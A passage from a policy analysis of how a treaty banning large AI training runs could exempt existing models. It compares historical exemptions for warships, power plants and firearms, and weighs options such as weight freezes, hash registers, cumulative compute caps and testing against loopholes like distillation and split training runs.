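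- The government could block training or deployment if a model passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei's system could apply to models already on the market. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, June 2026) reports that he wrote in an earlier essay that the release of models that fail safety tests should be "blocked or reversed". InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026), a Greek news report on the same essay, explains that he would limit this power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

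Both Amodei and the bill's sponsors would let a government withdraw an existing model because of its abilities. The bill would also halt advanced development, without waiting for test results, until a new department had written its rules. Amodei's plan would let companies continue until a model failed a test or crossed a threshold. His approach avoids stopping safe work, but it relies heavily on tests that can underestimate a model's abilities, as the gap between Astra's two scores on the same games shows.

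The waiting period is the most relevant of his rules for a ban that exempts existing models. It restricts only one use of a model, and evaluators inside the company might be able to tell forbidden research from ordinary work, which an inspector monitoring chips from outside could not. In its present form, though, the waiting period would do little under a training ban. Three months after the last exempt model was finished, all of the exempt models could be used to develop better training methods indefinitely, so the restriction would have to last as long as the ban.

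Anthropic plans to try a much shorter wait of 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). To strengthen its security and alignment, it has also postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, and more than 100 others will follow. These are real sacrifices for a company that had sold shares to the public eleven days before the essay. But Anthropic can reverse them, and Amodei himself argues that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

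Casar replied on the day the essay came out that "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Amodei is also asking for laws, and he would let states pass stricter ones and would keep companies liable for harm even when they comply. The two disagree about whether safety work can keep up while development continues.

In his argument about foreign competition, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States alone withdrew every model its companies had released in the past year, it could lose that lead immediately, whereas a pause on training would erode it over months. A treaty that also bound China would remove most of the objection about foreign competition, but only for models that both governments could find and switch off.

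## Earlier bans that exempted what already existed: warships, power plants and firearms

No government has enforced a ban on large training runs, so there is no direct evidence of how the owners of exempt models would behave. But governments have restricted other new things while exempting existing ones, and some of those exemptions lasted long enough for researchers to measure the results. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to stop building battleships but kept many they already had. In the 1970s the US Congress required costly pollution controls on new power plants but not on old ones. In 1986 and 1994 Congress banned new firearms of certain types but let owners keep the ones they already had.

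### Seventy warships, listed by name

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on 6 February 1922 to limit competition in capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The full text is in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of the Foreign Relations of the United States series of diplomatic papers. The negotiators listed 70 existing ships to exempt by name, rather than exempting ships by date or size. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their other capital ships, including those still under construction.

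With a few exceptions, no navy could start a new capital ship for ten years. After that, a navy could replace a ship 20 years after its completion, but only with one of 35,000 tons or less. Britain could keep HMS Hood, which already exceeded that limit at 41,200 tons, but would have to scrap it once a replacement was ready.

Because the list settled in advance which ships qualified, a navy gained nothing by rushing to finish one. Negotiators could also bargain over individual ships. The United States could complete two more battleships if it then scrapped two older ones, and Britain could build two new ones if it scrapped four. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, explains that Britain had no battleships under construction, and that the two new ships made up for its disadvantage in quality. Governments could make a similar list of the largest AI models, but not of every fine-tuned version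 of an open model.

The treaty also barred signatories from giving or selling warships to foreign navies, so an exempt ship stayed with its owner. The MIRI draft has no such rule for model weights.

### What a navy could change on a ship it kept

Owners can improve an old ship, as they can an old model. The treaty let navies rebuild the ships they kept, but only to defend them against air and submarine attack. A navy could add deck armour against bombs, or bulges, which are compartments along the hull that absorb the force of a torpedo. These additions could add no more than 3,000 tons to a ship's weight. The navy could not change the side armour, or the calibre, number or general type of mounting of the main guns. The treaty made an exception for France and Italy, which could thicken their armour and fit larger guns, up to 16 inches.

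The allowance was a total for each ship, so a navy could not add 3,000 tons at every refit. The post-training cap that Scher and colleagues propose instead applies to each run, and it is the same whether the run repairs a fault or adds a new ability. Both limits are fixed amounts, so they allow a proportionally larger change to a smaller ship or model. The 3,000 tons came to 9% of the weight of the USS Maryland and 14% of that of the USS Florida.

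Navies used the allowance and also looked for improvements that the list of forbidden changes did not mention. In the 1920s the United States added bulges and deck armour to six of its older battleships and replaced their coal-fired boilers with oil-fired ones. American and British officials argued over whether a navy was allowed to raise its existing guns to a steeper angle to make them fire further. In the 1930s Japan lengthened the Haruna and gave it new engines, which raised its speed to about 30 knots. Italy thoroughly rebuilt the Conte di Cavour, which added about six knots to its speed.

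New engines were hard to justify under the rule that rebuilding had to serve defence against aircraft and submarines. But the treaty set specific limits on guns and armour and none on speed, which made the rule easier to interpret loosely. A treaty that capped only the FLOP spent on an exempt model would encourage owners to improve it in other ways, such as by building better software around it.

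The naval rule was much easier to check than a limit on training would be. A heavier ship sits lower in the water, and rebuilding kept a ship in dock for months, where foreign observers could learn of it. Further training leaves a model's file the same size, and a large company could finish a run at MIRI's cap in under an hour. Defensive changes are also easier to separate from offensive ones on a ship than in a model, because thicker decks do not increase the range of the ship's guns.

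### Condemned hulls that became aircraft carriers

A navy could also save a ship from scrapping by turning it into an aircraft carrier. The treaty limited new carriers to 27,000 tons, but each country could have two of up to 33,000 tons. The treaty let countries build these two from capital ships they would otherwise have had to scrap, with the stated aim of saving money. The United States converted the Lexington and the Saratoga, and Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga.

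The negotiators regarded carriers as a young technology. The treaty classed all those already built or under construction as "experimental" and let navies replace them at any age. The negotiators understood the value of the battleships they gave up, but they could not foresee how valuable carriers would become. Within twenty years carriers were the most important warships in the Pacific, and the Akagi and the Kaga took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

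An AI treaty could repeat this mistake if it let the owner of a banned model reuse its weights for a purpose that seemed harmless at the time. Exceptions for specialised uses would need regular review, since a new method could make a specialised model more widely useful. The naval powers agreed to hold a conference on technical developments about eight years after the treaty took effect, but the conversions were complete by then.

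### Power plants that were exempt until modified

The Clean Air Act let old American power plants run without the pollution controls required of new ones, but owners could lose this exemption if they changed their plants. In 1970 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set emission standards for new industrial plants. In 1977 Congress added stricter rules and a permit system, together known as New Source Review. For large new coal-fired boilers, the 1977 rules effectively required a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust gas.

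Congress exempted old plants partly because adding pollution controls to an existing plant costs more than building them into a new one. The working paper *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites an EPA estimate of $25 million to $150 million to install a scrubber on a 100-megawatt boiler. Lawmakers also expected the old plants to close without being forced to, because they thought a plant lasted about 30 years. One senator predicted that most of the coal plants then over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years.

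An old plant lost its exemption if its owner modified it. Congress defined a modification as "any physical change" to a plant, or a change in how it operated, that increased emissions. Taken literally, this could include replacing a leaking pipe, so the EPA exempted routine maintenance, repair and replacement. It also decided that running a plant for more hours would not, by itself, count as a modification. Most AI proposals treat use the same way, since running an exempt model more often does not train it.

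### How much repair makes an old plant new

The Wisconsin Electric Power Company (WEPCO) tested the exception for routine maintenance in the 1980s. Its Port Washington plant had five coal-fired units that entered service between 1935 and 1950. Their steam drums had cracked and their air heaters had deteriorated, and the company had shut one unit down because a drum might burst. Instead of retiring the units in 1992 and 1999 as scheduled, WEPCO planned to replace these parts and run the plant until 2010. The project cost $70.5 million, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Wisconsin Elec. Power Co. v. Reilly* (1990).

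Clay (1988), a senior EPA official, concluded in the memo *Applicability of Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and New Source Performance Standards* that this was not routine. WEPCO replied that replacing a worn part with a similar one changes nothing, because the plant works as it did before. Cudahy (1990) rejected that argument for a federal appeals court in *Wisconsin Electric Power Company v. Reilly*. Congress had written "any physical change", and he warned that the company's reading would open "vistas of indefinite immunity" from the law. Under that reading, an owner could have kept an exempt plant running forever by replacing one part after another.

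The EPA lost on another point, its method for predicting whether emissions would rise. It had compared the plant's recent emissions with the most the plant could emit after the work. Under that method, a unit that had run for 4,000 hours a year was treated as if it would run for all 8,760, so almost any project would appear to increase emissions. The EPA later explained that the court had told it to use past operating conditions where they allowed a more realistic forecast. An AI regulator would face a similar choice. If it measured a retrained model by the most the model might do with the best harness, nearly every change would fall under the rule, but if it measured the model by ordinary use, it could miss dangerous abilities.

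After WEPCO, owners still had to judge case by case whether work was routine. In 2003 the EPA tried to replace that judgement with a cost threshold. Its new rule would have treated replacing equipment with an equivalent as routine if the work came to no more than 20% of the cost of replacing the whole unit. An owner could then have rebuilt nearly all of a unit in five separate projects. A federal appeals court suspended the rule before it took effect and struck it down in 2006, again because of the words "any physical change".

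The 20% rule had the same weakness as a cap on each training run, since nobody had to add the projects together.

### Measuring by the hour or by the year

Duke Energy challenged how the EPA measured an increase in emissions. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke made 29 extensive improvements to its power plants without the required permits, according to the Federalist Society's *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corp*. Some of the plants were so worn that they were often or always out of service. Bialek and colleagues, citing court documents, report that replacing parts of the boilers cost several times as much as the original generating unit.

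The repaired plants could run for more hours but emitted no more per hour. If a boiler emits one ton of sulphur dioxide an hour and repairs increase its running time from 4,000 to 7,000 hours a year, its yearly emissions rise from 4,000 tons to 7,000. Duke argued that only the hourly rate counted. The standards created in 1970 used that rate, and Congress had borrowed their definition of "modification" for the 1977 permit system. Gremillion (2007) notes in a law review article, *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corporation*, that the EPA had earlier changed its permit rules to match that definition, but without mentioning an hourly rate.

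An appeals court agreed with Duke, but the Supreme Court overturned that decision in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corporation* (Souter, 2007). The Court ruled that the EPA could define the same word differently in the two programmes, and so could count yearly emissions in the permit system. Rabinowitsh writes that the ruling closed part of a loophole, "at least for now".

The dispute over hours and years closely resembles the choice between limiting each training run and limiting a model's cumulative compute. Courts could be too slow to settle a similar dispute over AI. The Supreme Court ruled 19 years after the first of Duke's projects, and an AI company could train a model hundreds of times in that period.

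The EPA's broad campaign against old coal plants, which began in 1999, depended heavily on old paperwork. According to Power Magazine, an investigation starts with a three- or four-page letter that might ask for every spending request since a plant opened. The response can run to tens of thousands of pages. A utility that replaces a 60-foot steam drum leaves invoices, contracts and a gap in its electricity output. An AI company that retrains a model on chips it already owns might leave only its own computer logs, so inspectors would have to secure those logs during the training.

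### Longer lives and postponed repairs

Old plants closed more slowly than lawmakers had expected. Bialek and colleagues found that more than 40% of the coal-fired boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018. That alone does not show that the exemption kept them open, because the original forecast could have been wrong.

*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, separates the exemption's effect from other influences, including each state's own sulphur rules. It finds that the exemption reduced a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. This implies a yearly chance of about 4% without the exemption and 1.6% with it. If those rates held for 20 years, 72% of exempt boilers would still be running, compared with 44% of the others.

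The exemption also led owners to run old boilers for about 1,150 more hours a year, because the boilers had no scrubbers to operate and so were cheaper to run. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues estimate that the extra sulphur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion of damage a year, which they call a conservative, back-of-the-envelope figure.

Other research suggests the effect depends on the industry. A 1999 study of printing and paint manufacturing, which Bialek and colleagues cite, found no significant link between the exemption and the age of plants. Scrubbers made new coal boilers unusually expensive, so coal plant owners had much more to gain from keeping their old boilers.

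Under an AI training ban, model owners would have even more reason to keep what they had than utilities did. A utility could still build a new plant, probably a more efficient one, if it paid for the controls, but the owner of a frontier model could not lawfully train another of the same size at any price. A boiler also wears out eventually, so its owner must either retire it or make the kind of repair that ends the exemption. Because weights do not wear out, a rule triggered by major repairs might never apply to a model that already worked well.

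The threat of losing an exemption can also discourage useful work. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, found that stricter enforcement of New Source Review reduced capital investment at vulnerable plants. They found no discernible effect on emissions or on inputs other than capital, although they had suspected that neglected plants would burn more fuel and pollute more. Their 2006 draft had reported suggestive evidence that plants lasted longer where environmental rules were strictest.

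These findings count against a rule that would withdraw an AI model's exemption after any further training. Owners might leave a security fault unrepaired to avoid losing the right to use the model. The power plant evidence does not show how much harm this would do. A plant with less investment kept working much as before, but an unrepaired fault in a model could let attackers exploit every copy.

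In 1990 Congress found another way to limit pollution from exempt plants, a trading system that capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from old and new boilers. Owners could keep an old plant, but they needed a permit for each ton it emitted. An AI regime could likewise let people keep old models and later add rules on how they use them.

### A closed register and a date of manufacture

Congress used two methods to exempt existing firearms. The Firearm Owners Protection Act of 1986 barred civilians from having a machine gun unless someone had lawfully possessed that gun before 19 May 1986. Machine gun owners had needed federal permission since 1934, so the government already had a register of lawful guns, and the 1986 law in effect closed that register to new civilian guns. Owners could still sell registered guns with official approval, but the number in lawful civilian hands could only fall.

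The 1994 ban covered magazines that held more than ten rounds and assault weapons, which the law defined as semiautomatic firearms of certain named models or with certain military-style features. Congress exempted any gun or magazine made before 13 September 1994, and owners could keep or sell it. There was no register of these items. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), a study funded by the Justice Department, reports that an early version of the bill would have required later sales of exempt guns to be registered. Legislators dropped this requirement to win more support.

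Without a register, officials had to work out each item's date of manufacture. The make and model in police records did not always show this, because some manufacturers sold a modified, legal gun under the same name as the banned one. An AI model's training date could be even harder to establish, because an owner can copy the model's file and change the date recorded on it, whereas a gun comes from a factory and often has a serial number.

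A register of machine guns also limits how many there are, because each entry covers one gun. Registering AI models could show which ones were exempt, but it would not limit how many copies people ran, because one entry would cover every copy of a model's weights.

### The rush before the 1994 ban

Gun manufacturers made far more assault weapons as Congress debated the ban. Koper and colleagues compared assault weapon production with production of other guns, using two-year averages. Their post-ban figures for assault pistols and rifles cover the modified versions that remained legal.

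| Type of firearm | 1990–91 to 1993–94 | 1993–94 to 1996–97 | 1996–97 to 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault pistols, later legal versions | +69% | −80% | −35% |
| All handguns | +47% | −47% | −10% |
| Assault rifles, later legal versions | +81% | −51% | +156% |
| All rifles | +22% | +8% | +18% |

The ban cannot explain all of the early rise. Crime was increasing, and a separate law on background checks probably also encouraged people to buy handguns. But assault rifle output grew almost four times as fast as total rifle output, and production of both assault pistols and assault rifles peaked in 1994.

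Buyers rushed too, and assault rifle prices rose 16% in 1994 and another 13% in 1995, then returned to their earlier level in 1996. Koper and colleagues think prices fell because manufacturers had made enough exempt guns to satisfy speculators. They also expected that any talk in Congress of extending the ban to more guns would raise prices and production again.

AI companies would have a stronger reason to rush than gun makers did. A gun maker had to produce every exempt gun before the deadline, but an AI company would need to finish only one very capable model, which it could copy afterwards. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a company with 100,000 H100 chips and six months' warning could complete about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP of training. That is three times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4, and the MIRI draft would exempt the resulting model.

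Some earlier laws and treaties discouraged such a rush by setting the cutoff date before the rules were final. The Clean Air Act's emission standards applied to any plant whose construction began after the EPA published the proposed standard. Owners could not avoid them by starting to build during the public debate. The Washington treaty classed carriers as experimental if they existed or were under construction on 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened, so a navy could not enlarge that group during the talks.

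### An exempt stock that lasted longer than the ban

About 1.5 million assault weapons were in private hands when the 1994 ban began, and the stock of large magazines was an estimated 25 million or more. The ban also exempted foreign magazines made before the cutoff, so importers brought in another 4.7 million from 1995 to 2000. This increased the lawful American supply of large magazines by nearly a fifth.

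The two stocks had different effects on crime. In the six cities that Koper and colleagues studied, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by between 17% and 72%, mainly because criminals used fewer assault pistols. Use of other guns with large magazines held steady or rose through at least the late 1990s in the four cities with suitable data, which Koper and colleagues attribute to the immense stock of exempt magazines and the recent imports. Before the ban, criminals used assault weapons in only about 2% of gun crimes and large magazines in 14% to 26%, so the exemption probably undermined the more important part of the law, the limit on magazines.

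Manufacturers also designed new guns to work with exempt magazines. Intratec, which had made the TEC-9, the assault weapon that criminals used most, sold a legal version without the threaded barrel and the shroud around it. It called this gun the AB-10, for "after ban". New magazines for the AB-10 could hold only ten rounds, but the gun also accepted the old 32-round magazines made for the TEC-9. An owner could therefore lawfully combine the two and have nearly the same weapon as before. An AI developer could similarly use distillation to combine a lawful new model with an exempt old one.

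Legislators had considered banning "substantial substitutes" for the named guns, but removed that provision from the bill. The Violence Policy Center (2004), which campaigns for gun control, estimated that manufacturers made more than a million slightly altered assault weapons during the ban. Opponents of the ban argued that the features in the law were largely cosmetic and that the banned guns worked like other semiautomatic firearms, as the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban* reports. Both sides had a point, because a manufacturer could comply by removing parts that had little to do with how the gun fired.

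The ban expired on 13 September 2004. Three months earlier, Koper and colleagues had written that its effects were still unfolding and might not fully appear for several more years, because the exemption had left so many guns and magazines in circulation. The supply of exempt AI models would not shrink over time as the supply of magazines does. Magazines break, get lost or end up in police storage, and each fits only one gun at a time, but a single copy of a model's weights could supply any number of new users for as long as a ban lasted.

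## Ways to limit the exemption, tested against the loopholes

Weights do not wear out, so governments that want an exempt model to stay roughly as capable as it was on the cutoff date have to write that limit into the exemption. They could require developers to freeze the weights, or allow some training and try to limit how much capability it adds.

### A freeze or a small allowance

A full freeze would forbid ordinary repairs to a finished model. When users discover prompts that make the model help with a cyberattack, its owner fine-tunes it to refuse them. Owners also train models to ignore instructions that attackers hide in web pages, and to update knowledge that stops at the date of the training data.

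Some substitutes would stay legal. An owner could connect the model to a search engine for recent facts and add a separate filter to block dangerous requests. The filter would be a small new model, so the rules on new training would apply to it. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filter. A filter is also less reliable when a model misbehaves during a long task, because it has to find one bad step among thousands of harmless ones.

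An allowance would permit real repairs, which need little computation. Suppose a model uses 500 billion parameters per token and its owner fine-tunes it on 20,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each. The usual formula gives:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^7) = 6 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 1/1,700 of MIRI's cap. But s1's fine-tuning raised a smaller model's AIME score from 27% to 50% with only 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. A cap large enough for repairs is also large enough for some improvements, so a regulator who wants to allow only repairs has to examine the training data and the result. Even then, some training does both. For example, training a model to write safer code can also make it better at finding faults in other people's code.

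One compromise is to freeze the weights by default and let owners apply to repair a named fault. Inspectors would read the training data and test the model before and after the repair. Repairs would take longer than under an automatic allowance, but owners would have no quota to use on general improvement.

### A closed register of fingerprints

To enforce any of these rules, inspectors must know which weights are exempt. Before the cutoff, each owner could compute a cryptographic hash of its weights and give the hash to the treaty's technical body. A hash is a short string calculated from a whole file by a public procedure such as SHA-256, which produces 64 characters however large the file is. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash.

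An owner could therefore register a private model without showing anyone its weights. Inspectors could later hash the weights loaded on the owner's chips and compare the result with the registered hash. For open-weight models, the technical body could calculate the hashes from the public files. Once the register closed, nobody could pass off a later model as an old one. That was possible with gun magazines under the 1994 exemption, because they were not registered.

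Harmless changes would break the match too. An owner who rounds the weights to 4 bits each, so that the model fits on fewer chips, gets a new hash without doing any training. Inspectors would have to repeat the rounding and confirm the result. A mismatch shows that the weights changed, but not how much training changed them. An owner could also register hundreds of versions saved during one training run and choose among them later, unless the rules allowed only one or two entries per run.

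If the register closed when the treaty took effect, companies would have the same reason to rush as gun makers had in 1994. Governments could instead exempt only models registered within a week of the rule's announcement. Companies could still lawfully train new models after that week until the treaty took effect, but would then have to give them up.

China used a similar measure in October 2026. Its draft rules on AI exports were open for public comment until 15 November, but a temporary duty to register certain transfers took effect on the day of publication, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The law firm Fangda says this duty also covers qualifying deals already under way.

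An announcement date would be hard on a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on an unfinished run. It would also move the rush earlier if news of the negotiations leaked. Governments could reduce both problems by making companies register their large runs before serious talks began, so that negotiators could decide on each run by name, as negotiators did with half-built warships in 1922.

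### Adding up the training

A cap on total training needs a rule for models that branch into several versions. Suppose the cap is 10^23 FLOP and an owner makes two versions of an exempt model, using 6 × 10^22 FLOP for each. If inspectors count each line of descent separately, both versions are under the cap. If they count all versions together, the total is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP and the owner has exceeded the cap.

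Counting along each line of descent is usually fairer, because it measures the training that went into one set of weights. One hospital then does not lose its allowance when another trains the same open model. But developers can merge versions with different skills by averaging their weights, so the count for a merged model should include the training of both parents, with any shared ancestor counted once.

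Nobody could keep such a ledger for every open-weight model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos) notes that Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. A ledger is more realistic for models in monitored data centres, but it would have to include even the runs below 10^22 FLOP that the MIRI draft leaves unreported.

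The cap could be a fixed number or a share of the original training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a share. They would count fine-tuning towards a legal threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, whether in one run or several. They derive the figure from a scaling law in which this much extra compute reduces a model's prediction error by 2%:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The result is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up. They chose 2% because the error varies by about 1% anyway, so a smaller improvement could be due to chance. They also wanted to spare ordinary fine-tuning, which usually takes far less.

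This calculation is weak because it treats fine-tuning as if it were more pre-training. R1-Zero's large gain in mathematics took about 0.3% of V3's pre-training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge possible exceptions, and quote a report that one method drastically improved a model's results with 0.1% to 1% of pre-training compute. They designed the 15% figure for a US reporting rule, since revoked, and not to set how much training to permit. If it were used that way, it would be very generous to the largest models.

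### Twelve runs under four designs

Suppose a company owns an exempt model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, about the same as Grok 4. It plans twelve further runs of 8 × 10^22 FLOP, each starting from the weights the last one produced. Together, the twelve runs would use 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under MIRI's limit for training a new model.

| Design | Limit on the total | Runs permitted | Training permitted |
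|---|---|---|---|
| Full freeze | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^23 FLOP per run | None | 12 | 9.6 × 10^23 |
| 10^23 FLOP for the lineage after the cutoff | 10^23 | 1 | 8 × 10^22 |
| One third of the original compute, for the lineage | 1.7 × 10^26 | 12 | 9.6 × 10^23 |

The cap on each run permits the whole plan because nobody adds up the compute across runs. Under the MIRI draft, however, inspectors could still refuse to approve the runs.

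The proportional cap does add the runs together, but their total of 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP is only 0.19% of the original compute. The company could carry out more than 2,000 such runs before reaching a cap of one third, and 937 under a cap of 15%. A 15% cap would restrict the owner of a weaker model much more. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, it would stop the same plan after six runs.

Only the freeze and the fixed cumulative cap block the plan. The cumulative cap still permits one run that uses about eight times as much compute as R1-Zero's training, so it would be risky to assume that the gain from that run would be small, even for a much larger model. A cumulative cap meant to allow little beyond repairs would have to be much lower than 10^23.

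Counting all the compute used since a model's training began would not help. A lifetime limit of 10^24 FLOP would leave this company no allowance, because its model was trained with 500 times that much. The same limit would let the owner of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP add another 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

### What a count of training can miss

The company could reduce its official total by treating part of the work as inference. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, a paper from 2026, divides the compute for reinforcement learning into three parts:

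total = generating answers + updating the weights + scoring the answers

If a model writes 100 answers to each question and its owner trains it only on the best one, generating the answers takes about 200 units of computation for every 6 used in training. Counting only the weight updates would miss about 97% of the computation.

A cap should therefore include all the answers an owner generates for training, even those it discards. It should also cover answers stored before the cutoff, because DeepSeek's 800,000 samples held most of what R1 needed to learn. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) treats the answers a model generates during training as another record of what it has learned. Regulators could require owners to declare stored answers when they register the weights, but undeclared ones would be hard to find because they are ordinary text files.

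Distillation raises the same problem between two models. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either applying the full rules to any student whose teacher was above the threshold, or making the student's threshold about ten times lower to reflect the compute that distillation saves. Under the MIRI draft, the lower threshold would limit a student to 10^23 FLOP in total. A student with 7 billion parameters could then train on about 2.4 trillion tokens instead of 24 trillion, and would probably learn much less well.

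The tenfold figure is uncertain. The examples cited are MiniMA, a small model whose developers used a fiftieth of the compute, and an experiment in which distillation saved 60%. In a related method called kickstarting, a student model learns first from a teacher model and then by trial and error, so it can surpass the teacher.

Banning all use of exempt models as teachers would remove the need to estimate the saving. The ban would have to apply only to deliberate collection of their outputs, and small collections would still be hard to detect.

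An owner could also make an exempt model larger through model expansion, which means copying its weights into part of a bigger model and training the result. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this takes 20% to 76% less compute than training the bigger model from scratch. At 76%, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match a from-scratch run of 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI draft defines pre-training as the run that first optimises a model's parameters, so the owner might argue that the new parameters qualify for the higher limit on new models. A short clause could prevent this by treating anything built from exempt weights as part of the same lineage.

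Extra computation at inference is harder to include. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They would add this equivalent to the training total, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with a thousand times the usual compute per request could count as a 10^26 FLOP model. They admit that running a model this way may be too expensive to be worthwhile.

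A ceiling on computation per request would be simpler for exempt models, because many of them are already over the training threshold. But it would miss gains like the one Astra made with a better harness. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that governments need separate rules for inference and that nobody has yet worked out what these would look like.

### Approving the data and testing the result

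A list of approved methods, like the one in the MIRI draft, would do little to limit a model like s1, whose gain came from well-chosen training examples rather than a new algorithm. Inspectors would need to approve the data as well.

They could read 1,000 examples in a few days, but would have to sample a set as large as R1's. Suppose an owner submits 800,000 examples as refusal training and 1% of them actually teach advanced reasoning. A random sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one of these. If the owner hides only 1,000, the chance falls to 46%. Nobody knows whether 1,000 examples would have much effect among 800,000.

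Testing the model after each change would catch improvements from any source. Testers should compare each new version with the one in the register, because small gains can accumulate unnoticed. Suppose they use 1,000 questions and the model answers about half correctly. A difference of less than about 4.4 percentage points between two versions could be chance. An owner who gained 4 points in each of twelve runs would pass every comparison with the previous version and finish 48 points ahead. A comparison with the registered version would detect the gain by the second run.

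Testers would also need questions the owner had not seen. Slow testing could delay an urgent security fix, so a regulator could let the owner install the fix at once, provided the owner kept the old weights and restored them if the new version failed the tests.

### Several tests instead of one

The gaps in counting compute have led some researchers to question thresholds altogether. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that many improvements to models, including extra computation at inference, are "completely ignored by compute thresholds" (quoted in Pistillo and Villalobos). MIRI cites her work for two other problems: the loose connection between compute and risk, and disagreement over what to count.

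Supporters of thresholds have mostly accepted these points and proposed a more limited role for them. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, want regulators to use a threshold as a filter that leads to closer scrutiny. LawAI (2025), a legal research institute, told a California working group that thresholds work best alongside exemptions, graded duties and tests of capability. MIRI instead expects compute to track capability better once a treaty restricts research on algorithms.

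The filter argument is a good reply to Hooker when the law only requires companies to report or test a model. If the threshold catches a harmless model, its owner wastes some time and money. The argument is weaker under a ban, which stops a new project at the threshold without a closer review, though a regulator could still review an existing model.

China's draft export rules show how a government might combine measures. A model would fall under them if it met any one of three tests:

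- its training took at least 10^26 calculations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten in certain assessments of performance, use or efficiency.

The ranking test could catch a small model that had become very capable through distillation or post-training, which the other two tests would miss. But The Standard reports that the draft does not identify the rankings. The law firm Han Kun also asks how officials would measure a model that uses only some of its parameters for each task, as DeepSeek-V3 does.

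A ranking would be a poor basis for withdrawing exempt models, because some models will always be in the top ten, even if all of them are safe. It would be better used to identify models for retesting if they had risen sharply since the cutoff.

The Chinese draft also distinguishes between using a model and acquiring its technology. Foreign customers could generally keep using Chinese models through websites and cloud services, but some transfers of the underlying technology would need approval. Beijing's aims are commercial as well as protective, and the rules do not limit training, but the same distinction would suit a treaty that let owners serve exempt private models and barred them from publishing or selling the weights.

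### When the exemption should end

An exemption could expire on a fixed date unless governments renewed it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the related question of when the ban itself should end. He finds that the arms control and environmental treaties he reviews mainly cover how a country can leave, and that none sets specific conditions for ending the treaty altogether.

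Finke recommends an initial treaty term of five years. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A country could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice.

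He rates a fixed term highly because everyone can tell when it has ended and many treaties have used one. But the end date has no connection to whether AI has become safe, and companies that expected the ban to lapse could prepare for that day. The owner of an exempt model would be especially well placed, since it could use the model to collect training samples and test ideas for five years, then begin a large training run on the first day after the ban.

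Whether an exemption lapses or continues by default matters more than how long it lasts. If it lapses unless both the United States and China renew it, either country can stop the use of models that have become dangerous. If it continues until both agree to end it, either can protect its own companies by refusing. Automatic lapse is therefore safer, but it gives each government a way to threaten the other's industry, and hospitals and businesses would have to plan for losing their models. Governments could reduce this harm by reviewing models individually, giving users notice, and immediately suspending only models that failed a safety test.

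### How the limits compare

In the table, "partly" means a limit makes a loophole smaller or easier to detect. The ratings assume inspectors can enforce the rule.

| Limit | Splitting runs | Distillation into new models | Better software and longer thinking | Better training methods | Rush before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full freeze | Stops | Misses | Misses | Partly | Misses |
| Register of fingerprints | Partly | Misses | Misses | Misses | Partly |
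| Fixed cumulative cap | Stops | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Proportional cumulative cap | Partly | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Counting generated samples | Partly | Partly | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Ban on exempt models as teachers | Misses | Stops | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Approved methods and data | Partly | Partly | Misses | Partly | Misses |
| Test after each change | Partly | Misses | Misses | Partly | Misses |
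| Expiry or regular review | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Cutoff at announcement | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | Stops |

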